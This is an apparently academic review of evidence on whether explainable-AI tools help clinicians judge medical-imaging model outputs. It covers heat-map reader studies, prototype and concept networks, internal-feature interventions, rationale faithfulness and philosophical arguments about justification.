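In a 2023 *JAMA* study, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested whether heat maps help clinicians notice a defective model. The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

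Each participant read nine vignettes, short written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each vignette included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest radiograph. For each patient, the participant judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and more than one could apply. The first two vignettes had no AI advice and established a baseline. The next six came with AI predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

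Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a model with a deliberate bias. According to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, each participant met one of these biases:

- The model always rated pneumonia as highly likely in patients aged 80 or over.
- It always rated heart failure as highly likely in patients with a body-mass index of 30 or more.
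- It always rated COPD as highly likely if a certain processing filter had altered the radiograph.

The explanations were heat maps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one for the pneumonia bias. The researchers had trained a model to predict age and presented it to clinicians as a pneumonia model, so the map highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had thought such maps were obvious and had expected participants to stop relying on the model.

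Baseline accuracy was 73%, and it changed as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change in percentage points | Resulting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | about 76% |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 | about 77% |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | about 62% |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 | about 64% |

The heat maps recovered only a small part of the loss. Healthcare Dive reports that the improvement was 2.3 points before rounding and was not statistically significant. Most of the loss was in specificity, because clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have.

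This is strong evidence that a heat map on the wrong part of the image does not reliably stop clinicians from acting on an unjustified output. But the researchers scored participants' diagnoses, not their opinions of the model. A clinician who accepted the biased model's prediction of pneumonia for an 85-year-old would be scored as correct if the patient had pneumonia, so accuracy is only an indirect measure of the ability to spot unjustified outputs.

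The results also don't show at which step the clinicians went wrong. Some may not have looked closely at the map, and others may have seen heat on the bones without realizing that the model was estimating age. For the COPD bias, no highlighted region could have shown them that an image filter was responsible.

Nearly 67% of the participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased. The researchers suggest that training might help, but it might not be enough, since a warning about shortcuts did not help people who saw SmoothGrad maps in Adebayo and colleagues' test.

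The task was easier than ordinary practice in one respect, because the maps highlighted areas away from the disease, whereas most false flags in the study by Chapagai and colleagues had heat on the chest. However, the participants were younger than average for their professions, and most did not interpret radiographs for a living. They also worked through a web survey, with no patient to examine.

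### Boxes, examples and correct advice

Explanations look more useful in studies of correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* describes an experiment with eight chest radiographs in which all the advice was correct. Some physicians saw marks on the image showing where the finding was, and others did not. The marks helped physicians who were not specialists in the task. But a study with only correct advice cannot detect overreliance, because agreeing with the AI always gives the right answer.

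A 2024 experiment by Prinster and colleagues involved 220 US physicians, including 132 radiologists, most of them still in training. Each physician looked at eight chest radiographs and then received advice from a supposed AI assistant, which was right on six and wrong on two. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites the experiment as evidence that the form of an explanation affects how clinicians behave.

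Half of the design used local explanations, which marked the important region of the patient's radiograph with a box. The other half used global explanations, which showed a typical example of the disease and stated that the AI had found the patient's image similar to it.

| | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with correct advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
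| Average time on correct advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Local explanations were clearly better when the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, about three in four diagnoses were wrong with either kind of explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be due to chance. There were too few cases with wrong advice to rule out a modest harm.

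The researchers also measured "simple trust", which is high when a physician quickly aligns the diagnosis with the advice. Local explanations increased it whether the advice was correct or wrong. At least part of the gain may therefore have come from physicians being more willing to agree, as in the example of the 100 radiographs.

Unexpectedly, when the AI's advice was correct, radiologists did better with local explanations than with global ones only if the AI reported low confidence, while other physicians did so only if it reported high confidence. The researchers suggest that radiologists may have been especially sceptical of global explanations of low-confidence advice.

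The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether a box is better than no explanation. Radiologists also drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand to imitate a good AI system. Because no network produced the advice, the boxes could make medical sense but could not reflect how a model reached its decision.

### Good explanations of wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested a real network's explanations on 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest radiographs but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 radiographs, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice was right 70% of the time.

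Three radiologists rated how much of the information in each explanation was medically correct, on a scale from 1 to 7. This is different from faithfulness, since a map that accurately exposed a bad reason would deserve a low rating. The researchers split the explanations at the middle of the ratings, which gave four kinds of case:

| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation rated low | Revealing | Confusing |
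| Explanation rated high | Misleading | Convincing |

Averaged over all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions. But heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points in the misleading and confusing cases. In the revealing and convincing cases, a map together with text raised it by 6.3 points compared with advice alone.

Written explanations without a heat map mainly made participants agree with the AI. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 6.2 points less accurate than with a heat map alone and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. In the misleading cases, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when they read a written explanation than when they saw no explanation. The same tendency to agree helped them when the AI's advice was correct but its explanation was poor.

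This is some of the best evidence for heat maps as a check on the AI, because poor maps helped people notice wrong advice. But a doctor who doesn't already know the diagnosis can't tell whether a convincing map belongs to a right or a wrong prediction. The researchers also chose their cases to cover the range of explanation ratings as evenly as possible. A hospital where most wrong flags have sensible maps would have more misleading cases, and the maps might do more harm there than in this study.

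### A heat map before the diagnosis

In most experiments, participants see the map and the AI's answer together. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed the two one after the other, which makes it easier to see what the map contributes. The participants were 40 radiographers, the professionals who take X-rays, and 54 students. They looked for fractures and other abnormalities in images of the arm and hand, first without help, then with a Grad-CAM map, and finally with the AI's diagnosis and confidence.

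| Average accuracy | No help | After heat map | After AI diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Seeing the heat map made no difference to clinicians' accuracy when the AI was right, but seeing the AI's diagnosis improved it considerably. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell after the map and slightly further after the diagnosis. The map most clearly reduced accuracy on images that really showed an abnormality. In the team's statistical comparison, accuracy on these images fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the map, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

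Students reported changing their minds after 23.5% of heat maps, and qualified radiographers after 14.3%. After all the feedback, accuracy on the examinations the AI got wrong had fallen by 9.6 points for students and 4.3 points for radiographers.

These figures are not a reliable guide to hospital practice. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, and each participant saw only three of the 21. More than 40% of participants used a phone, and accuracy without help was 52%, barely better than chance. The study shows that a heat map can make things worse under poor conditions, but a better network or a proper screen might change the result.

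### Specialists and working tools

Specialists may get less from a map because they can already find the relevant area. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

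In a 2025 study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were more accurate on average when they saw explanations along with the AI's predictions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 79.9% with predictions alone (95% confidence interval 77.0% to 82.6%) and 82.7% with explanations added (80.3% to 85.0%). With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

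For radiologists, an explanation may save time even if it does not improve the diagnosis. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), expert radiologists received either a list of predicted findings or the model's full written reasoning and a structured report. The reasoning and report saved them substantial time. With only the list, they still had to go back to the image to find and describe the abnormality. Some of the saving must have come from having a report to edit rather than from the explanation.

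The radiologists in that study also rated statements about their experience, including one that the AI had not biased them toward wrong conclusions. They mostly agreed with the statements. Such ratings are weak evidence, because people may not notice when an AI has biased them. In Prinster and colleagues' experiment, the type of explanation changed what physicians did, but made no clear difference to how useful they found the advice or how confident they felt.

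*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026) concerns a more complicated task, deciding how far a cancer has spread. The study includes interviews with radiologists who had used three kinds of explanation. One kind let them check whether the AI had identified a lesion correctly, but not whether it had reasoned correctly from the lesions to a stage.

Radiologists can also reject wrong advice by relying on their own reading. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) reports on radiologists who used a fracture detector for children with brittle bones. When most of the radiologists disagreed with the tool, they were right on 76 of 86 occasions. The study did not test explanations, and the count leaves out any mistakes by the tool that most of the radiologists accepted.

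Results across studies are mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, another review from 2026, found 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. The studies covered many medical tasks and kinds of explanation, so these counts don't estimate how often a heat map helps a radiologist.

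### Why more trust is not better judgement

In many studies, researchers ask clinicians how much they trust the AI, partly because a questionnaire is easier to run than a test with known diagnoses. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* reviewed seven studies of medical imaging, and in four of them explanations were associated with higher trust. In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) also found that explanations generally increased clinicians' trust and confidence, but often increased their mental effort too.

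Higher trust would be an improvement if it were limited to correct outputs. A doctor who accepted every flag would report high trust but catch no false alarms. In a survey of 33 physicians reported in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% considered it important for AI to explain a diagnosis, but half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across the types of explanation tested. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* uses the term "white box paradox" for the danger that a persuasive explanation of wrong advice will create unwarranted trust.

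Trust and accuracy can move in opposite directions. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports more accurate diagnoses with explainable support. But clinicians' trust ratings averaged 4.62 when they saw how much each feature contributed, compared with 4.95 when they saw the Centor score, a standard checklist for strep throat. Participants in Rainey and colleagues' study also trusted the AI less by the end, although their overall accuracy had risen. Some loss of trust was reasonable, since the AI was wrong on nearly half of the examinations.

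People also judge a model by the style of its explanations. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI, but the same network made the predictions in all four. Participants thought the version with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text. They liked text best and heat maps least, even though text alone led to more mistakes when the AI was wrong.

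Doctors may trust an AI more when its reasons match their own. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians trusted the AI slightly more when its explanation included the same features of a skin lesion as theirs. The correlation was only 0.087, so agreement explains very little of the variation in trust. Agreement can also mislead, as when a scar looks like pneumonia to both the doctor and the network.

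Clinicians' distrust of a model is no better evidence of its accuracy than their trust, unless someone checks it against the model's outputs. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists evaluated heat maps from a model for a muscle disease and complained that the highlights were too broad. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned toward distrust. Their complaints were about the maps, and the model's diagnoses could still have been good.

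### Limits of the experiments

Nearly all of these studies used selected cases on a screen, with no consequences for a patient. Clinicians saw between three and a few dozen cases with each kind of explanation, and usually got no chance to learn from their mistakes. After months with a tool, a radiologist might learn which maps to ignore, or stop looking at the maps altogether. Kayser and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not follow such changes. Their participants took 36.0 seconds per radiograph with advice alone, 39.6 with a map and 43.1 with a map and text. The extra time could matter more in a busy clinic.

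The samples are often small. Gambetti and colleagues found that studies typically had fewer than 25 clinicians. The 2026 review with the neurosurgeons rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. Students and non-specialists are easier to recruit than radiologists, but results from Rainey and colleagues and from Prinster and colleagues suggest that they respond differently.

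Some study designs cannot separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the advice. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax* (2026), six intensive-care doctors read radiographs without help and then again with the software's heat maps. Any improvement could come from the map, from knowing that the software had found something, or from a second look. A third reading condition, with the software's answer but no map, would have helped separate these effects.

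Another useful control is to give clinicians a deliberately wrong explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes such a test for insulin doses, in which the researchers shuffled the features and their stated contributions without telling the doctors. If doctors did as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content of the explanations could not be helping them. Reader studies of heat maps could do the same by showing a map from another patient or from a network with random weights.

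Another approach is to withhold doubtful predictions, so that clinicians do not have to recognize the bad ones. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's advice too readily, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by using the true diagnoses, with some errors added for realism, but a hospital would have to choose without knowing the diagnoses.

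## Evidence from inside the network and from written rationales

A doctor who wants to know how a network came to flag a radiograph needs more than a marked region. Some networks are built to include an intermediate step that people can read. With ordinary networks, researchers can change internal values and see whether the output changes. Models that produce text can also write out their reasoning, although the text may not describe what the model did.

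### Prototype networks

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with prototypes, which are parts of training images. This comparison is a step in the network's calculation, not an explanation that a separate program adds later, so developers often call these networks "interpretable by design".

In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues illustrate the design with a network that distinguishes emperor penguins from royal penguins. Its early layers turn a photograph into a 2-by-2 grid, with a list of numbers for each position. The network has five prototypes, which are lists of the same kind taken from training images. For each prototype, it finds the best-matching position in the new photograph and records the similarity. For each species, it then multiplies the similarities by fixed weights and adds the results.

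| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Neck patch | 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Black back | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| Royal beak | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Yellow crests | 2 | 0 | 15 |

The emperor score is 10 + 30 + 7 = 47 and the royal score is 5 + 80 + 30 = 115, so the network outputs "royal penguin". The prototype names are only for the reader, since the network doesn't name its prototypes.

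The usual display shows the prototypes with the highest similarity. If it shows only one, the explanation for this photograph is "royal beak, 8". A second photograph, with similarities of 6, 7, 1, 8 and 2, produces the same display. But the emperor score is now 137 and the royal score is still 115, so the network's answer is "emperor penguin". The royal beak was part of the calculation both times but was not enough to determine the answer.

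Soria and colleagues' remedy is to apply abductive explanations, which are sets of features that guarantee the output, to similarities instead of pixels. In the simplest version, a program adds prototypes to the explanation in order of similarity until no other answer is possible. With only the royal beak fixed at 8, the other similarities could range from 0 to 8, and the emperor score could reach 216 against 120 for royal. Adding the neck patch fixes its similarity at 3 and limits the remaining three to at most 3. Even in the worst case for royal, it then scores 95 and emperor scores 81, so these two prototypes guarantee the answer. The neck patch is evidence for an emperor penguin, but it belongs in the explanation because it matched so weakly.

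This check needs only simple arithmetic, so it avoids the slow verifiers that pixel explanations require. But the prototype explanations can be very long. The table gives the average number of prototypes needed for a guarantee in four of the seven image collections tested.

| Images | All predictions | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.8 | 8.8 | none in sample |
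| Cars | 24.9 | 12.3 | 140.6 |
| Birds | 239.3 | 217.0 | 352.0 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 896.6 | 867.6 | 940.8 |

Soria and colleagues conclude that the ten best-matching prototypes are usually not enough, and that nearly all the standard explanations for these models are therefore misleading. That is a little too strong, because their check allows every combination of similarities within the limits, including some that perhaps no photograph could produce. A display that fails the check has no guarantee, but it may still hold for every real image.

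The group's earlier paper, *Towards Abductive Latent Explanations* (2025), tested only bird images, with a less accurate network. Explanations always needed more than ten prototypes and used 427 of the 2,000 on average. The paper concedes that calling an explanation of that length interpretable would be dishonest.

Wrong predictions needed longer explanations, so length might be a useful warning of error. But it may add little information beyond the network's confidence, because a network that only narrowly favors one answer needs more prototypes to secure it. None of the datasets was medical.

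For a chest radiograph, a prototype network could show a doctor that one area resembles part of a particular training image. This would accurately describe a late step in the calculation, but ordinary layers compute the resemblance, and it could come from an opacity or from a tube crossing the opacity. The doctor could at least look up the earlier patient. If that patient did not have pneumonia, the resemblance would be a poor reason to flag the new radiograph for it.

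### Concept models

A concept model scores a list of named findings, then computes the diagnosis from those scores alone. Developers choose the findings and need training images labeled for each one.

Suppose a model scores a radiograph 0.9 for opacity, 0.2 for effusion and 0.1 for an enlarged heart, and weights these scores by 3, 1 and −1 to calculate a pneumonia score. The result is $2.7+0.2-0.1=2.8$, which is above a threshold of 1.5. A radiologist who sees no opacity can change 0.9 to 0, which lowers the pneumonia score to 0.1. The radiologist then knows that the model went wrong in scoring opacity, and that this error added 2.7 to the pneumonia score.

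This is much closer to the reasons colleagues give each other than a heat map is, but only the second stage is readable, because an ordinary network still produces the "opacity" score. If most training images with opacities also had a portable-scanner marker, the score might depend on the marker, and the model would report an opacity in a healthy lung whose image had one. The exact scores can also carry information about things other than the findings they are named for. A model could learn to give opacities from one hospital 0.84 and those from another 0.81, and use the difference to estimate each hospital's pneumonia rate. Rounding each score to yes or no would limit this.

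Like MYCIN's rules, the weights in the second stage also need medical support that the model does not contain.

### Finding a feature and changing it

Most radiology networks have no readable stage, so researchers look for meaningful patterns among their internal values. Finding a pattern, such as the information about race in Banerjee and colleagues' disease network, does not show that the network uses it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a causal claim requires changing the pattern and measuring the effect on the network.

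A common way to find features is to train a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that approximates the values in one layer as a sum of a few patterns from a large collection:

$$z\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Here $z$ is the layer's list of values, $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is a fixed pattern, and $f_i$ is the strength of that pattern in this case, which is usually zero. A researcher can switch feature $i$ off by subtracting $f_i d_i$ from $z$ and running the rest of the network, or turn it up by adding a multiple of $d_i$.

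In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. They extracted 16,384 features from its middle layer. A general language model described each feature after reading 50 pieces of text, some that activated the feature and some that did not. The team tested the descriptions by checking how well they predicted whether a feature would be active on new text.

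Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) predicted this well, while 7,500 (46%) did worse than chance. The good ones described features such as chest tubes, a twisted or calcified aorta, and the use of "however" in a report. The model that wrote the descriptions saw no images, so it may have missed features that respond to something visible.

The team then amplified selected features with good descriptions and generated new reports for 7,906 chest X-ray studies. Another language model judged whether each report had changed in the intended way, in other ways, or not at all. Even for the best feature, only 11.3% of reports changed purely as intended. Across the features tested, about 35% of reports did not change.

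In one case, the original report mentioned a patchy opacity that might be an infection and said there was no pleural effusion. When the effusion feature was turned up, the new report described a small left effusion, and the opacity became a streak that might be a collapsed part of the lung. The intervention caused the new finding, but nothing about the patient had changed. Turning up another feature, described as being about notifying someone of findings by telephone, added a pneumothorax to one report.

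These experiments show that some internal features can influence a report. They are weaker evidence about how MAIRA-2 normally writes one, because the team added the same amount of the feature at every position in the text. It can also be correct for a report not to change, for instance when it already mentions an effusion. Bouzid and colleagues suggest that the features may not separate concepts cleanly, or that the method of changing them is too crude.

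### When switching a part off makes no difference

Researchers can also switch off a component of the network itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes this test for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information the model takes from each patch of an image. Researchers remove a head, measure the change in performance, and infer whether the task needed that head.

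Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, examined the 144 attention heads of a vision transformer on 200 chest X-rays. In 123 of the X-rays (62%), one head attended much more to the top-left corner, where hospitals often print text, than to the centre. In one X-ray, it placed 34.6% of its attention on a single patch containing part of a printed label. When the researchers replaced the corner with realistic-looking tissue, the head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected images and hardly changed in the others.

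They then switched off the same head in a similar transformer trained to diagnose chest X-rays. This changed the model's label for 10 of the 200 images, or 5%. The rate was 4.9% for images where the head had favoured the corner and 5.2% for the rest. Switching off two more heads changed about 10% of labels, and again the effect was no greater for the images where the head had favoured the corner.

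Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other parts of the network carry the same information. This is possible, since covering the marker also left the output unchanged in the toy pneumonia model with two routes to a flag. But the result fits equally well with a simpler explanation, that the classifier doesn't use the text. The researchers had shown that the text affects where the head attends, but not that the head affects the diagnosis.

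The head also appeared in a model trained on ordinary photographs, which had never learned to diagnose anything. Covering the corner with a plain grey square made the head attend to that area even more, so the head may simply respond to contrast. A more direct test would be to paint out the text and see whether the classifier's diagnosis changes.

### Making a classifier rely less on a chest drain

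Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, changed what a classifier relied on. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, which is easy to see on a radiograph. The team trained a classifier on 1,152 radiographs, of which half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showed neither. The classifier could therefore fit the labels equally well by detecting either the disease or the drain.

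They tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. Its accuracy on the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

To reduce the reliance on drains, the team first located them in the internal values. They took a separate, balanced set of 600 radiographs and subtracted the average values for images without a drain from the average for images with one. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction $v$. The classifier's score is a weighted sum of the internal values, with weights $w$, so $w\cdot v$ measures how much the score rises as the values move in the drain direction. The simplest version of the method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

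$$\text{loss}+\lambda\,(w\cdot v)^2$$

The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The earlier layers did not change, so they still carried information about the drain, but the penalty favored classifiers that relied on it less. Every version of the penalty closed most of the gap to balanced training.

The team also tried to find the shortcut without drain labels. A language model examined 120 internal features that distinguished the two groups of training images and rated how likely each was to be irrelevant to the disease. It flagged features for tubes, electrode leads, printed text and image borders. Penalties based on these ratings worked as well as or better than the balanced classifier in several cases. The method relied on the language model having already learned something about what counts as evidence of a pneumothorax.

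This is good evidence about how the classifier reached its answers, since reducing its reliance on the drain had the effect one would expect if it had been using the drain. But the repaired classifier was still poor. With only two possible answers, random guessing would be right about half the time in every group, and 56.0% is barely better. With 25 patients in a group, the improvement from 33.3% to 56.0% amounts to about six patients.

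A drain is a bad reason for the flag because doctors insert the drain after they have found the pneumothorax, so they learn nothing new from the flag.

Facts about patients also matter when the network relies on a better sign. Suppose causal tests show that a network flags a pneumothorax because of a thin line near the edge of the lung. Radiologists look for that line too, but a skin fold can produce a similar one. In one hospital, 80 of 100 flagged patients might have a pneumothorax, while in a ward where skin folds are common, only 30 of 100 might. The network would work the same way in both places, but a doctor would have much better grounds for believing the flag in the first, and only data about patients can show that difference.

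### Written rationales

Models that process images and produce text can generate explanations of their answers in ordinary medical language. Kayser and colleagues found that written explanations made clinicians more likely to agree with wrong advice, so it matters whether these explanations describe what led to the answer.

A model of this kind writes one piece of a word at a time, and each piece depends on the image and on everything already written. A rationale can therefore influence the answer only if it comes first, and even then the image also affects the answer directly. Training usually rewards text that resembles what experts write. Radiologists do not write "this patient had a portable scan, so pneumonia is more likely", so training would do little to make a model mention the scanner marker, even if the model used it.

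Bhowal and Mahanta (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested whether the answers of two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, depend on their written reasoning. They used 1,000 questions about radiology images for each model and drew their main results from those with a fixed set of answers, mostly yes or no. The test worked like this:

1. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer.
2. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, and worked out which answer the new text implied.
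3. The researchers put the edited text in place of the model's own reasoning and let it continue to an answer.

Where the edit implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5% of the time and MedGemma 61.6%. The rates were lower, at 33.3% and 55.9%, when the researchers presented the edited text as outside evidence. In that setting, rewording the text without changing any clinical details changed only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so the edits changed answers mainly through their clinical content.

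The written reasoning therefore influenced the answer in most cases, but the answer did not follow the edited text in roughly a quarter of LLaVA-Med's cases and more than a third of MedGemma's. Both models responded least to changes of side, which is worrying because a clinician inserting a drain needs to know the correct side.

A model can also pass this test with an incomplete rationale. Suppose a portable-scanner marker makes a model write "there is an opacity", and that sentence then makes it answer "pneumonia". Changing the sentence to "there is no opacity" would change the answer, so the rationale would count as faithful even though it never mentions the marker.

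Researchers can look for omissions by planting a cue and checking whether the rationale mentions it. Bhowal and Mahanta describe an experiment in which Moll and colleagues gave a chest X-ray model a fake opinion attributed to a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Cues in the text changed the explanations more than cues in the image did, and the quality of an explanation was a poor indicator of whether the answer was right.

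Another approach is to tie each statement in a rationale to a place in the image. In *S-Chain*, Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) introduced a collection of 12,000 medical images in which experts drew boxes and linked them to steps of reasoning. They report that models trained on it produced rationales that matched the images better. A doctor can check whether a box contains the opacity that the rationale mentions, but a correct box does not show that the opacity led to the model's answer.

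A rationale can be useful even if it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. If it mentions an opacity and a fever, and the patient has both, the doctor has reasons to suspect pneumonia, whatever made the model suggest it. The doctor still has to confirm each statement and look for evidence that the rationale left out, such as an earlier radiograph showing that the opacity has been there for years.

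## Arguments about what would justify an output

A doctor who sees a pneumonia flag has to decide whether to act on it. Critics and defenders of explanation tools disagree about how much a heat map or a rule can help, and much of the dispute turns on a short argument:

1. An explanation tool reports which features influenced the output.
2. Influence is a fact about the model.
3. Whether the output is justified depends on whether those features are good grounds for the diagnosis.
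4. So the tool's report cannot, by itself, show that the output is justified.

The conclusion is modest, because it allows a heat map to be one piece of evidence among others. But if it is right, most of the justification for an output has to come from something else, and people disagree about what.

### Does the tool report the real influences?

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that an explanation need not give the actual reasons for a network's prediction, because it comes from a surrogate model that imitates the network. A doctor who reads it may think they understand the network better when they understand only the imitation. Babic and colleagues call this "ersatz understanding" and warn that it can make doctors overconfident.

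This criticism applies more to surrogates than to other tools, because a class activation map uses the network's own weights and a proved explanation is derived from its arithmetic. Babic and colleagues also argue that a surrogate cannot imitate the black box perfectly, because the two would then be identical. That is a fair point about surrogates, but an explanation can be partial without being false. For example, the statement "this network flags every image with a scanner marker" could be exactly true even though it leaves out almost everything the network does.

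A report that misstates the influences on an output is even less useful as a justification. The more interesting case is a tool that reports them accurately.

### Are those influences good grounds?

One model that predicted outcomes for pneumonia patients treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable, and authors on both sides use this example. Supporters of explanation call this an error, because asthmatic patients did well only because they received aggressive intensive care. The philosopher Alex John London replies that the model had learned the risk of death under standard treatment, and that for many patients it was probably wrong to expect anything else from it.

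Both sides have a point, because they are asking different questions. Asthma may justify predicting that a patient will survive with the usual care, but it is a very bad reason to send the patient home. Either way, an explanation tool would report that asthma lowered the predicted risk.

The asthma example also answers the objection that a feature's influence is some evidence about patients, not only a fact about the model. The objection is partly right, because training fits a network to data on real patients, so a feature with a strong influence probably correlated with the outcome somewhere. But asthma did correlate with survival in the data, and treating asthmatic patients as low-risk would still have been dangerous.

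A more practical objection is that doctors can use their medical knowledge to supply what the tool leaves out. If a tool correctly names an opacity as the main influence, a doctor who knows that pneumonia causes opacities has a reason to take the flag seriously. But heat maps only mark regions, without naming what is in them. Grote (2023) writes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that they show clinicians "where to look but not what to see". The doctor has to guess why the marked region mattered, and will probably assume it was for the same reason it would matter to a doctor.

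Some researchers guess from heat maps what their own models relied on, and treat the guess as evidence that the models are sound. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* reports that Grad-CAM maps overlapped the nuclei, granules and cytoplasm of the cells, and concludes that this gave a "qualitative assurance of our model's validity". But heat on a nucleus could reflect its shape or how darkly the laboratory had stained it, and a network that relied on the stain might fail at another laboratory. *Deep Learning Multi-Modal Melanoma Detection* credits a network with "more reliability" because it seemed to use the border of a skin lesion, as a dermatologist would. The comparison covers only one benign and one malignant lesion, so it cannot show how often the network is right.

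A wrong guess does the most harm when it affects a decision about one patient. *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors the trust, transparency or protection from bias that people hope for in such decisions. It recommends rigorous validation instead, including tests on outside data. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites it for a point central to the argument, that an explanation of how a model arrived at an output does not show that the user should accept the output as true. The 2025 paper defends explanation tools, but it accepts this point and adds that it applies to explanations of every kind.

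### Explanations that take a justification away

A report of what influenced an output can still undermine that output. A doctor who learns that a flag came from the text marker of a portable scanner no longer has a good reason to rely on the flag. Researchers used heat maps this way when they audited hospital images for shortcuts. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare*, a review, considers the maps better suited to finding a model's incorrect focus than to truly explaining it.

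This is compatible with the argument, which only denies that a report of influence is enough to establish a justification. But it is tempting to go further and treat a map with nothing suspicious on it as reassuring. Suppose a network produces 1,000 flags, of which 500 are wrong. The heat lies mostly outside the chest for 5% of the wrong flags and 1% of the correct ones:

| | Wrong flags | Correct flags | Share wrong |
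|---|---|---|---|
| Heat mostly outside the chest | 25 | 5 | 83% |
| Heat mostly on the chest | 475 | 495 | 49% |

A strange map is a strong warning here, but a sensible one only lowers the chance that the flag is wrong from 50% to 49%. A sensible map would be more reassuring if most wrong flags came with strange maps, but few did in the hospital data from Chapagai and colleagues.

A heat map that highlights a marker in the image removes a reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia, but it gives no reason to believe that the lungs are healthy. Medical knowledge is also incomplete, and Grote points out that clinicians may find it hard to tell whether an unexpected region is an artefact or a meaningful pattern that people have missed. Clinicians also have to notice that a map is strange. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, most of the harm from the biased models remained when clinicians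 saw maps that exposed the bias.

### Relying on a tested black box

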